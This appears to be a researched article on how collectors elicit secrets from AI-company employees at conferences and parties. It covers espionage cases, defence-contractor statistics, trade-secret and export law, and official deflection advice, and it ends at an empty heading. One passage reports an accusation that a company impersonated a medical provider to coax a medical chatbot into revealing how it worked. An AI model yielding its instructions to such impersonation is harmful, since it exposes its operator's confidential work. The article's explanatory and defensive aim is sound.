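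The least obvious problem is that an employee often can't tell whether something is already public. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its main programme in 2025, and akkikiki estimated having seen or heard about fewer than 1% of the presentations. If a man at a party tells a researcher that he saw her team's method on a poster that morning, she has no quick way to check. He may be lying, or he may have seen a similar method that a university group found independently. In either case, she may think it is safe to discuss the method with him.

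Attendees know that much research goes unpublished. Brian Wilt, who heads data work at the self-driving company Waymo, told Sources that his friends were mainly talking about how much research the leading AI companies were doing that would probably never appear in a paper. Because unpublished research is a normal subject of conversation, a collector who brings it up won't stand out.

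## What cases are known, and how common are they?

American defence contractors provide the best public figures on how often collectors approach people at conferences. Such approaches are routine, but nobody has published figures on how many succeed. In several well-documented cases, spies questioned scientists or engineers at lectures and over dinner, but they seldom got the secret they wanted through talk alone. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which a collector drew an AI company's technical secrets out of an employee in conversation.

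### What defence contractors report

Companies that do classified work for the American government must report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). In fiscal 2024 they submitted more than 32,000 reports, and the agency identified more than 2,700 incidents. According to the security news site HSToday, the agency's 2021 figures covered incidents of concern, in which a foreign entity was probably trying to get protected information or technology, or to compromise an employee.

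Conferences, conventions and trade shows were the method of contact in 8% of the 2024 incidents, or about 220. The share was similar before the pandemic, at 9% in fiscal 2019 (DCSA, 2021), although that was a percentage of contractors' reports rather than of the incidents DCSA picked out from them.

The 8% figure describes only how collectors made contact. According to DCSA's 2021 brochure, a collector at an event may ask outright about classified work, or may try to draw out information in casual conversation during the event or afterwards. The figure covers both, so elicitation could account for far fewer than those 220 incidents.

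DCSA (2026) did not list elicitation among the most common methods when it announced its latest report. Sending a résumé was the most common, at 28% of reported attempts. Exploiting experts, for instance through paid consultations, made up 21%, and exploiting business relationships 16%. But these categories, especially the paid consultations, could include a good deal of elicitation.

Email was the most common reported method of contact, at 32%, four times the share for conferences. But a suspicious email is easier to report, because an engineer can reread it and forward it to her security office, whereas after a skilful elicitation she remembers only a pleasant chat. If employees are more than four times as likely to report a suspicious email as a suspicious conversation at a conference, then conferences account for more approaches than email does. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it could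 easily be that high, since participants in the Scharff experiments underestimated how much they had revealed even though they knew that someone was questioning them.

There is also an error in the other direction, because most reported contacts turn out not to be serious. The 2,700 incidents are about one in twelve of the reports. Officials have given higher figures. DCSA's director counted 3,000 to 4,000 serious reports out of more than 32,000, according to DVIDS, the Defense Department's media service. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, another official cites 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 a year, or up to one in six. The officials may have been describing different years or using different thresholds for what counts as serious.

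The total has grown by about a third since fiscal 2021, when DCSA received nearly 24,000 reports. Foreign collectors may be making more attempts, but contractors may also be getting better at reporting them. DCSA is now running a campaign urging employees to report more, so the total will probably keep rising even if collectors don't make more attempts.

The technologies that collectors wanted most included aeronautic systems and software. For AI companies, the biggest limitation of the figures is that they cover only contractors with security clearances. A company that builds language models and does no classified work has no duty to report to DCSA, and no comparable public count exists for the AI industry.

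### Two physicists and the atomic bomb

Two attempts to question physicists in the 1940s are unusually well documented. The first was in December 1944, when Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear programme, gave a lecture in Zurich, in neutral Switzerland. Moe Berg, a former major-league baseball catcher, attended for the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. According to Nicholas Dawidoff's biography, *The Catcher Was a Spy* (1994), Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if anything he heard suggested that Germany was close to an atomic bomb.

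The lecture didn't help Berg, who had studied languages and law, because it was about the mathematics of colliding particles. He learned more at a dinner given by Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist who was helping the Americans. Another guest told Heisenberg that he had to admit the war was lost. Heisenberg agreed, but added that it would have been good to win it. Berg took this as a sign that Germany had no bomb on the way. Berg then left with Heisenberg and kept asking him questions as they walked, and Heisenberg didn't discover who he was.

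Heisenberg's remark contained no physics, but it was valuable because a listener who knew the background could work out something about the project from it. An engineer's complaint about not being able to take leave until March could be valuable for the same reason. Berg didn't have to provoke the remark, because someone else at the table did.

Berg was right about the bomb, but the remark was weak evidence, because Heisenberg could have said the same thing if he had expected a bomb to arrive too late. A few weeks earlier, American investigators had captured German nuclear papers in Strasbourg that showed much more directly how little progress the Germans had made. The dinner mainly gave the Americans some reassurance from a separate source.

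In November 1945, the Soviet Union sent Yakov Terletsky, a physicist working for its intelligence service, to Copenhagen with 22 prepared questions about the American bomb for Niels Bohr, who had advised the American project during the war. Bohr told Western intelligence about the approach and kept his son Aage, also a physicist, in the room. He gave general answers and relied on the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government had published that August.

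In the 1990s, a former Soviet spymaster claimed that Bohr had helped the Soviet bomb programme. By then, the questions put to Bohr and his answers had come out of the archives. The physicists Hans Bethe, Kurt Gottfried and Roald Sagdeev reviewed them in the Scientific American article *Did Bohr Share Nuclear Secrets?* (1995) and concluded that he had not helped the programme.

Bohr knew who wanted the information and had time to prepare, so this was hardly elicitation from his point of view. It is still a useful example of deflection, because he stayed courteous and talked at length without giving anything away. He also had an advantage over AI researchers, because a single published document set out what he could say. A researcher at NeurIPS would have to remember which of several thousand papers had mentioned a method.

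### An invitation to Nanjing

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used academic invitations to meet engineers. In 2017, the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics invited an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, to speak about the use of composite materials in engines. These materials make fan blades and casings lighter. According to American prosecutors, the engineer's hosts paid him $3,500 plus travel costs and introduced him to Xu. Xu used a false name and claimed to work for a provincial association that promoted science and technology.

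An invitation, a modest fee and dinner with the hosts are normal in academic life. Xu's requests came later and gradually became more specific. By early 2018 he was asking for information about GE's designs and how the company developed them. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, which would have let him choose what to request next.

By then the FBI had found out about the trip, and the engineer was cooperating with its agents. He arranged to meet Xu in Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets. He received a 20-year sentence and returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

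The convictions were for conspiracy and attempt, so they don't establish that GE lost its fan technology. The case is good evidence that an intelligence service will use a lecture invitation to begin a relationship with an engineer. It is weaker evidence that conversation can draw out a valuable design secret, because Xu wanted files and had to ask for them. Designing a fan blade takes a lot of exact data, which would be as hard to pass on over dinner as a lab's training code, while the lab's choice of data mixture would be much easier to pass on.

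### The CIA's conferences

Western intelligence services have used scientific conferences too. The journalist Daniel Golden reports in *Spy Schools* (2017) that the CIA secretly spent millions of dollars staging conferences around the world to attract Iranian nuclear scientists. The other participants generally didn't know the CIA was behind the events. Officers attended disguised as students, consultants or exhibitors.

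The CIA's main difficulty was separating a scientist from the guards who travelled with him. Once, it arranged for kitchen staff to make the guards ill, and an officer then knocked on the scientist's hotel door. The officer said he was from the CIA and invited the scientist to leave with him for the United States.

That was recruitment, since the officer said who he was and what he wanted. Small talk at a conference could help the agency decide which scientist to approach, but Golden's most detailed example is about a defection, not a fact that someone let slip. His account also relies heavily on former intelligence officers, who had reasons to tell a good story and whose version outsiders can't check. If they were telling the truth, a conference with a real programme and real speakers may still have a sponsor that isn't what it seems.

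### Dinners in Tokyo

Japanese police have described a slower approach by officials at Russia's trade mission in Tokyo. They said that in 2004 one official met an employee of a Toshiba semiconductor subsidiary at an electronics show near the city and introduced himself as an Italian consultant. The two met repeatedly over food and drink. The employee passed on company information about semiconductors and received about a million yen (roughly $9,000) in total. The Russian left Japan before the police sent the case to prosecutors in 2005.

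In a similar case, Tokyo police arrested a former employee of the telecommunications company SoftBank in January 2020. They suspected him of taking confidential information from the company's computers for an official at the same mission. The case again involved meals and payments. SoftBank said the material was work manuals and not especially confidential, and the Russian embassy dismissed the affair as spy mania. A court later gave the man a suspended sentence.

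Collectors may ask for unimportant documents early on because handing them over gets the target used to the arrangement. Both men would have understood at some point that they were selling something. The first meetings may well have involved elicitation, but there is no public transcript of them. The police had money and documents to trace, but if the Toshiba employee had only talked about his work for an evening, the case would probably never have become public.

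Spy cases come to light when someone pays for information, copies documents, confesses or writes a memoir. The most successful elicitations involve none of these, so what we can learn from the public record is limited mainly to failures and conversations that led to payment or copying.

### No confirmed case at an AI company

The evidence that people draw secrets out of AI researchers in conversation consists of general claims and unexplained leaks. Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could learn important methods at San Francisco parties, but he didn't describe anyone doing it. Nobody has shown that the rumours about GPT-4's design started with someone collecting secrets.

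The clearest criminal case about AI secrets involves copying documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* that Ding had stolen over 2,000 pages of Google's private AI documents while quietly setting up a company in China. An engineer could summarise some of those pages in conversation, but not all of them.

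The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that elicitation is rare. A target who doesn't notice can't report it, and one who later realises she said too much has a strong reason to keep quiet. Her employer has little to gain from announcing the loss. Even if both came forward, a prosecutor would find it hard to prove what two people said in a noisy bar.

On the other hand, people in the AI industry talk to reporters about nearly everything else, including boardroom quarrels and abandoned projects, and thousands of researchers have left one company for another. If collectors were regularly extracting important methods, one might expect at least a few former employees to have publicly described a conversation they later found suspicious, though some may have done so privately. It's reasonable to think that state and commercial collectors try elicitation in the AI industry, because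 they do it in other industries, but there is no good basis for estimating how often they get anything valuable from AI companies.

### What Congress heard

Witnesses at several congressional hearings in 2026 warned about spying on AI companies. In June, the House committee on competition with China heard from David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026) reported that lawmakers described a Chinese campaign of economic espionage, hacking and commercial investment. Shedd listed human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, among the methods. Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that others at the hearing cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

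The House Intelligence Committee held its own hearing on 21 July, summarised in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that if you work for China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. He blamed the shift towards counterterrorism after 2001, which took resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers inside American companies.

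Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the committee that counterintelligence now has to protect a wider range of targets, especially private companies. He also expected AI to change how agencies detect human spying, because it can do kinds of analysis that people can't. Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said many American states are poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying.

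None of the four witnesses described a case of elicitation, as far as Defense One reports. Cilluffo's remark is a sensible inference about what a Chinese intelligence officer would want. All four are former officials, and they could not have mentioned a secret case in a public hearing even if they knew of one. They were also asking for more attention and money for counterintelligence, as people who have spent their careers in national security often do.

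David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, was more specific in later testimony to the same committee. He said the government and the leading AI companies should organise around at least three threats: hacking, employees who betray their company, such as Ding, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In April, the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to carry out distillation on an industrial scale.

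Feith's list does not include conversation, although the testimony comes close to mentioning it. Feith contrasts the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worked in the New Mexico desert, with today's AI companies, whose employees travel, change jobs and publish research. That openness helps innovation but also gives spies more opportunities.

Leaving elicitation out may reflect how little of it anyone has documented, but other threats may also deserve higher priority. A hacker who steals a model's weights gets the whole product, and distillation reproduces some of its abilities without an employee's help. Elicitation can do neither and is better suited to finding out what a company plans to do next, which hackers might also learn from its internal messages.

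### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over a hidden recording device. The complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that staff found the device on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

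Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. If the allegations are true, somebody was willing to take a considerable risk to hear what OpenAI's executives say aloud. But this would be eavesdropping rather than elicitation, and skill at deflecting a stranger's questions would not have protected the executives.

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. He isn't charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, though officials described the case as part of a fight against technology theft.

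Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also say that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

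On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond (Compton, 2026, *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed*). The judge cited a lack of evidence that he had been spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). In the request for his release, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly assuming their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, relaying CNBC's reporting).

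### The Nvidia affair

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) describes a case closer to elicitation at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. According to the article, Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, lost his job as chief executive in November 2026 over an affair, which he acknowledged, with a woman suspected of spying for China. The article says American officials believe that the Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, an executive at the data-centre company Megaspeed, and that surveillance reportedly showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but doesn't think that anyone compromised company secrets or national security.

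Couples often talk about their work, so if the officials are right and one partner was secretly collecting information, some of those conversations would meet the definition of elicitation. But the collector would have relied mainly on trust built over a long relationship, which a stranger at a conference party doesn't have. The public reports don't describe a question that Alice Huang asked or a technical fact that Jensen Huang revealed, and "passing information" could refer to chip designs or to gossip about whom he had met in Washington.

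Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says that an approach to an executive may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. Later signs include persistent questions about sensitive business matters and requests to meet influential colleagues. O'Neill was describing such approaches in general, not how the relationship at Nvidia began.

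## When is it illegal to draw out or tell a secret?

In the United States, asking people about their work is usually legal, even if the answer turns out to be a trade secret. Lying about who you are to get the answer is probably illegal. Courts have said little about the methods in between, which include most of the techniques in the FBI's catalogue. The person who answers may be in more legal trouble than the person who asked, because she had promised her employer to keep the information secret.

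The main civil law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a company sue in federal court. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It doesn't have to be written down, so a data mixture or a failed approach could qualify even if a researcher carries it only in her head.

A company can win by showing that someone acquired its secret by "improper means". The U.S. Code (2021) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Reverse engineering, independent discovery and other lawful ways of learning something don't count.

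### An honest question

A recruiter might give his real name and company and ask a researcher what she worked on last year. A judge ruled on a similar case in 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued OpenAI over a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn xAI's methods for reinforcement learning and post-training.

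Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in June (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). She said that employers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that she couldn't infer from such questions that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". Li denies wrongdoing in a separate suit, and OpenAI says it never hired him or acquired xAI's secrets.

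xAI can't amend its complaint again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) notes, but the ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a company with better evidence might do better. That evidence is hard to get. At an earlier hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that they couldn't show encouragement until discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents (Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports the exchange). A company that suspects elicitation has the same problem. It needs some evidence of what the collector said before a court will help it find more.

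The law is harder to apply to an honest question with a hidden purpose. Culbert, Jordan and Turoski (2009), in *Competitive Intelligence White Paper*, an overview for company lawyers, point out that a true statement can be a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows that an omission makes it misleading. A man who introduces himself as a doctoral student but doesn't mention that he also consults for a rival lab might fall under that rule. Someone who says nothing about himself probably wouldn't, since strangers at a party don't normally have to tell each other their motives.

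### A false identity

"Misrepresentation" most obviously covers a collector who lies about who he is, but two cases that look like clear precedents ended without a lasting judgment against the collector.

In 1982, an Exxon division that sold office equipment was losing sales to Continental Data Systems, a small company with software for injury lawyers. By Continental's account, an Exxon marketing manager had a woman he was about to hire pose as a law firm's consultant and ask for a demonstration. He came along as her friend, a consultant from Chicago, and asked the salesman many questions. By her account, he said afterwards that they "really didn't get much", so she borrowed the sales manual and copied it.

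In *Continental Data Systems, Inc. v. Exxon Corp.* (1986), Judge Newcomer let Continental's trade-secret claim go ahead. Exxon had suggested that Continental needed to show a breach of confidence, but he replied that acquiring a secret by wrongful means could be enough. That matters at a conference, where a stranger owes the target's employer no duty of confidence. *What Is "Misappropriation" of a Trade Secret?*, a chapter in a guide for lawyers, lists the case as an example of conduct that courts have held improper. But Newcomer only assumed that Continental's account was true in order to decide whether the claim could continue.

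MGA accused its rival Mattel, which makes Barbie dolls, of having employees use false pretences to get into private showrooms at toy fairs. A jury found that Mattel had misappropriated 26 trade secrets, and the trial judge upheld $85 million in damages (Loeb & Loeb, *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc*, 2011). Two years later an appeals court threw out the verdict on the procedural ground that MGA's claim didn't belong in that trial, without ruling on what Mattel's staff had done (Chief Judge Kozinski, *Mattel, Inc. v. MGA Entertainment, Inc*, 2013). MGA sued again, but in 2019 a California appeals court agreed that it had waited too long (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *MGA Entertainment, Inc. v. Mattel, Inc*, 2019).

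Lying about one's identity isn't always improper, either. In a patent dispute between the plant-based food makers Impossible Foods and Motif, investigators for Impossible's lawyers posed as a meal-kit company at a trade show where Motif was giving out samples. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware observed in *Impossible Foods Inc. v. Motif Foodworks, Inc* that most authorities let lawyers' investigators pose as ordinary customers. But the question concerned professional rules for lawyers, and anyone at the show could have had the samples. When the investigators asked about ingredients, Motif's employee told them the information was proprietary.

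AI companies have made similar accusations, but without getting a ruling. Troutman Pepper (2023), a law firm, describes how the startup Arthur AI concluded that a supposed customer worked for a competitor, Arize AI. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused Pathway Medical of impersonating a medical provider to coax the chatbot into revealing how it worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). If true, Pathway used a kind of elicitation on a chatbot. The suit ended after another company bought Pathway, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says it left the main legal questions unanswered.

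### A false technical claim

Suppose the collector gives his real name and employer but knowingly makes the false claim that a model trained mainly on other models' text always collapses. This is a misrepresentation in the ordinary sense, but it is unclear whether it is one in the legal sense, and there seems to be no reported ruling on it.

The traditional claim for misrepresentation that Culbert and colleagues describe requires the victim to have relied on the falsehood. A researcher who corrects a false statement hasn't relied on it, because she knows it's wrong, and this helps the person who made the statement to draw her out. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also excludes lawful means of acquisition from its definition of improper means, and no general law forbids making false statements about machine learning at a party.

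The Act's definition of improper means doesn't mention reliance, which counts against the collector. Most states have adopted a model law with a similar list of improper means. The Guide to Protecting and Litigating Trade Secrets explains that this list is only illustrative and can extend to otherwise lawful conduct, such as flying over a competitor's half-built factory to work out the layout. A judge who disliked the collector's trick might treat it the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can tell its staff not to correct strangers far more easily than it can put a roof over a building site.

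A company would probably have a better case when the target believes the lie. If the collector tells the target that her manager has already described a method to him, or shares an invented figure "in confidence", she relies on the lie because she answers out of trust. The guide cites a decision about a comparable lie, in which someone pretended he meant to pay for a secret. If reliance matters, the deliberate false statement is the safest lie for a collector to tell, because it works only when the target sees that it's false.

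### A question to someone who has promised secrecy

Most employees of leading AI companies have probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and a collector from the same industry would know that. If he asks an employee for a figure she has promised to keep secret, he may be inducing her to break that promise. In ABA Journal's *Ideas from the Front*, a lawyer warns that even an innocent-looking question to a rival's wholesaler about a release date could lead to liability if the wholesaler had signed such an agreement.

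Lin's ruling suggests that general questions such as "What did you work on?" are safe, since they have plenty of harmless answers. A specific question such as "How many tokens did you use?" has no harmless answer if the company keeps the number secret. The case for inducement would be much stronger if an employee declined to answer and the questioner then offered her a job if she answered. It isn't clear how a court would treat one specific, friendly question asked without pressure.

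Even if someone does nothing improper to learn a secret, the Act forbids him to use it without the owner's consent if he has reason to know that it came from a person with a duty to keep it. An engineer who asks an honest question over drinks, hears a rival's data mixture and copies it in the next training run could therefore be liable. A related rule covers secrets that someone learns by accident or mistake, provided he discovers the accident or mistake before he has materially changed his position, for instance by building a product around the secret.

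### When it becomes a crime

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to obtain a trade secret "by fraud, artifice, or deception". Those words describe a deliberate false statement more clearly than "misrepresentation" does, but a prosecutor has to prove much more about the collector's state of mind than a company does in a civil suit.

The Act has two main offences. For theft of trade secrets, the collector must act knowingly, intend to use the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014). For economic espionage, he must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or one of its instrumentalities or agents, under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section. An instrumentality can be a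 company or laboratory that the government substantially controls, but a company isn't one merely because it is foreign. The maximum sentences are 10 years in prison for theft and 15 for espionage.

The doctoral student who takes a hallway idea home to a state-funded laboratory would rarely meet these tests, because the idea would have to be a trade secret and he would have to know he was obtaining it wrongfully. An intelligence officer who went to the party to collect secrets would be much easier to convict, if anyone could prove what he said. He wouldn't have to succeed, because attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's report, prosecutors can often also charge people accused of economic espionage with acting as unregistered foreign agents.

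The Act applies abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone does something in the United States to further the offence. A conversation between two foreigners at a NeurIPS party in Sydney might fall outside it.

European law is less specific. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, forbids unauthorised access to a company's documents and files, and any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". A court could apply that phrase to a false identity, and perhaps to a false technical claim, without asking whether the target relied on the lie. But the phrase makes it hard for people to know in advance what is illegal. Like American law, the directive allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, and requires owners to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets. It covers only civil claims and leaves criminal penalties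 to the member states.

### What the speaker risks

A typical confidentiality agreement forbids a researcher to disclose confidential information, whether or not it qualifies as a trade secret. She can break the agreement by accident, and being tricked may be no defence. Her employer is more likely to dismiss her than to sue her, since a lawsuit over one remark would be expensive and draw attention to what she said. Civil trade-secret law may also apply, because it covers disclosure by someone who knows she has a duty of secrecy. The Economic Espionage Act probably doesn't apply, since a careless speaker doesn't intend the secret to benefit anyone.

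Once a leaked fact is generally known, it is no longer a trade secret, and the employer can't enforce trade secret rights in it even against people who had nothing to do with the leak. Telling one person doesn't necessarily have that effect, but a number that half the guests at a party know may no longer be protected.

Careless talk also helps a defendant argue that the company didn't take reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The ABA Journal describes a plane passenger who saw another company's secrets on a laptop someone had left open. The passenger's lawyer thought that information displayed so openly didn't qualify as a trade secret.

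Courts don't require companies to protect their secrets perfectly. In the Mattel case, according to Loeb & Loeb, the jury could consider common practices at toy fairs, such as sign-in sheets and confidentiality agreements, along with how MGA had protected similar secrets and how far Mattel had gone to get in. Continental's salespeople needed a vice-president's permission and the customer's promise of confidentiality before they could lend out the manual. An AI company that invited guests to hear its engineers discuss failed training runs over cocktails would have a harder time winning a lawsuit against one of them over what they heard.

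Newcomer also accepted that a combination of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact is public. That might help a company against a collector who pieced together remarks from several employees. But if he obtained the remarks honestly and drew the conclusion himself, he could argue that he had worked it out independently.

### Speech as an export

The researcher can also break American export rules by talking. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of certain technologies, and a spoken exchange about them with a foreign national counts as a "release". If it happens inside the United States, it is treated as an export to the country where the listener most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Listeners with American permanent residence or asylum are exempt. A speaker may therefore need a licence for a conversation at a conference in San Diego, and the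 listener's badge won't show their nationality.

Two exclusions protect most scientific discussion. The rules don't cover technology that is already published, which includes technology presented without restrictions at a conference open to the interested public, such as in a NeurIPS poster. They also don't cover fundamental research, meaning work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. An AI company's unpublished method usually fits neither exclusion, so the next question is whether the government controls that kind of technology.

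For AI, export controls mostly cover hardware. An engineer could need a licence to explain the unpublished design of an advanced AI chip to a foreign colleague. Most methods for training language models are not on the control list, although tighter restrictions apply to embargoed countries, certain named organisations and military uses.

One export control applied to the models themselves, though it hardly matters for conversation. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The Commerce Department later told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the department withdrew a final rule meant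 to rescind parts of the original, which seems to have left the weights control legally in place but unenforced. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to judge the risk for themselves.

### What employers may not forbid

American law protects some disclosures even when a confidentiality agreement forbids them. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or a stranger who says he works on AI safety.

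California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection at companies that train the largest models, but only for employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company can't use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself, and it can't punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. She can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Other engineers have to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

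The National Labor Relations Act also protects most private-sector employees who aren't supervisors when they discuss pay and working conditions with each other or act together to improve them, which can include talking to a union or a reporter. It may not protect one employee complaining to a stranger. California law goes further and doesn't let employers stop staff from disclosing their own pay or information about working conditions. An AI company therefore can't guard against elicitation by telling engineers never to talk about their jobs.

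Complaints about work can contain secrets, however. "I've worked every weekend this month" only describes working conditions, but "I can't take any leave until the model comes out in March" also reveals a release date, which the company may have good reason to protect. An engineer could make the same complaint about leave without mentioning the model.

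## What can training teach, and does it work?

Official training on elicitation teaches people what to keep to themselves, how to recognise common techniques, and how to politely deflect questions. The advice is sensible, but the agencies' guides cite no evidence that it changes what people say. Experiments on related kinds of deception suggest that a specific warning can help briefly, but that general awareness courses achieve very little.

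### The official advice

The FBI advises people to know which information they shouldn't share and to be suspicious of anyone who seeks it. Its brochure then lists eight polite ways to deflect a question:

- Refer the person to public sources, such as a website or press release.
- Ignore an improper question or remark and change the subject.
- Answer with a question of your own.
- Ask "Why do you ask?"
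- Give a nondescript answer.
- Say that you don't know.
- Say that you would have to clear it with your security office.
- Say that you can't discuss it.

Pointing to a public source probably suits scientists best. It is honest and helpful, and it moves the conversation to something both people can discuss. Answering with a question also works well at a conference, where most people would rather talk about their own research. "Why do you ask?" can sound like an accusation in a bar, and a trained collector will have a cover story ready, but it gives the target a moment to think.

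A nondescript answer is the riskiest of the eight. It is harmless when someone asks how work is going, but when the collector guessed 20 to 40 trillion tokens, the vague reply "somewhere in there" gave away more than two bits of information.

"I don't know" is a lie if the target does know, and a colleague standing beside her may contradict it.

A refusal can reveal something if a researcher uses it selectively. Suppose a rival wants to know which of four methods her team uses to keep training stable, and names them one at a time. If she says "no, not that" to the first two and "I can't discuss that" to the third, he can guess that her team uses the third. To avoid this, she has to refuse every guess in the same way, including obviously wrong ones.

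The Center for Development of Security Excellence gives defence staff a similar list, but adds that they can feign ignorance, as elicitors themselves do, and ask the elicitor to explain what he knows. His answer might show how much he has already heard, but asking also prolongs the conversation, and if he gives a generous explanation, the staff member may feel that she owes him one in return.

### Before and after an event

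Researchers need to know which answers are secret before they can deflect a question, and they can't work that out during a conversation at a party. DCSA therefore advises contractors to do much of the work before the event. They should ask the agency about threats specific to that event, check presentations for protected material, and brief staff on what is protected and what they may release. DCSA also says staff should learn about elicitation techniques and know whom to contact if something unusual happens.

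DCSA also wants employees to keep their travel off social media. That would be a sacrifice for AI researchers, many of whom post that they are attending NeurIPS because they want strangers to get in touch.

DCSA (2021) offers a more useful idea for AI companies, advising hosts of foreign visitors to develop "standard, acceptable responses" to sensitive questions that may arise. The advice is for hosting delegations, where the host has agreed the topics in advance. Anything might come up at a party, but an AI company can predict many of the questions that matter to it, such as how many chips it used, how long the run took, how much data went in, and when the next model is coming out. It could write a reply to each of these on a single page.

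DCSA wants employees to report any contact they receive after an event from people they met there. The National Protective Security Authority advises British academics to trust their instinct and report anything suspicious to their head of department when they return.

Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but people in the Scharff experiments underestimated how much they had revealed, so a researcher who has been skilfully questioned may not realise there is anything to report.

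The Center for Development of Security Excellence recommends debriefing everyone who attended. The wording of the questions probably matters a good deal. Asking "Who did you talk to about work, and what did they want to know?" might bring up a pleasant stranger whom attendees wouldn't mention if asked "Did anyone seem suspicious?" If three colleagues each remember a man who guessed at the size of the training data, with a narrower range each time, the security team can recognise a pattern that none of them could have noticed alone.

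The SECURE Center tells travelling researchers to be careful with people who are overly eager for specifics, especially about unpublished work, but that would describe many good scientists at a poster session. It also mentions two warning signs that don't require anyone to judge a stranger's intentions: false name tags and business cards that don't match the person's stated affiliation.

Defence personnel who fail to report a collection attempt can face fines or prison, according to the Center. Employees of an AI company that does no classified work have no such duty. Their employer could impose its own penalties, but someone who suspects she has already said too much may then keep quiet.

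### A reply to each technique

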